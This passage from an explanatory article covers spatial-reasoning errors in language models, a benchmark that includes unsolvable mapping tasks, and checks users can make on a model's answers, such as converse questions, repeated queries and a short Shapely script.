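Using software for the calculations removes the errors in arithmetic and geometry that made up much of the measured gap on coordinates. The model can still misread the question or choose the wrong operation, and the resulting wrong answers look more trustworthy because they come with a map and decimal places. The same problem arises when a model translates a question for a logic solver.

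Some requests can't be answered because the necessary data doesn't exist. GeoBenchX, a 2025 benchmark by Krechetova and Kochedykov for models that carry out multi-step mapping tasks, deliberately includes unsolvable tasks. These are valuable in a test of tool use because mapping software will usually produce some result from whatever data it receives, so the model has to recognise and report that a task is impossible. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would not penalise a model for always producing a map.

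### Checks a user can make

The easiest check is to ask the question in reverse. After asking which direction Reno is from San Diego, a user can ask in a new conversation which direction San Diego is from Reno. The answers should be opposites, such as "north-west" and "south-east". If they aren't, at least one is wrong.

A user can also check compositions this way, because the converse of a composition is the composition of the two converses in reverse order. For example, the user can check TPP followed by EC by asking for EC followed by TPPi, since both give {DC, EC}. The user can check conceptual neighbours in both directions too, which would have exposed GPT-5.2's mistake about PO in the run where it got EQ right.

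The converse check can't detect an error that a model makes consistently in both directions. A model that wrongly places Reno north-east of San Diego will probably also place San Diego south-west of Reno and pass the check. GPT-5.2's 24 persistent errors on RCC-22 came in mirror-image pairs, so comparing each answer with its mirror image might not have revealed any of them.

Repeating the question catches occasional mistakes. Each repeat should be in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it. Rewording the question also helps. "Does any part of the plot lie in the flood zone?" and "Is the plot entirely outside the flood zone?" should get opposite answers, so a model that tends to say "yes" will contradict itself. At GPT-5.2's average cost in the benchmark, asking three times would cost about 13 cents. If the answers differ, it's safer to look up the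 correct one than to go with the majority answer.

Calculating the relation in software is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on the model. With Shapely, a free library for the programming language Python, checking the two rectangles from the earlier WKT example takes four lines:

```
from shapely import from_wkt
a = from_wkt("POLYGON((0 0, 4 0, 4 3, 0 3, 0 0))")
b = from_wkt("POLYGON((4 0, 7 0, 7 3, 4 3, 4 0))")
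print(a.touches(b), a.relate(b))
```

This prints `True FF2F11212`, which matches the answer worked out by hand. The coordinates should come from a map or an official dataset, because coordinates from the model would bring its errors into the check. Simple directions can be checked without a program. In an atlas, Reno is at about 119.8 degrees west and San Diego at about 117.2, so Reno is further west.
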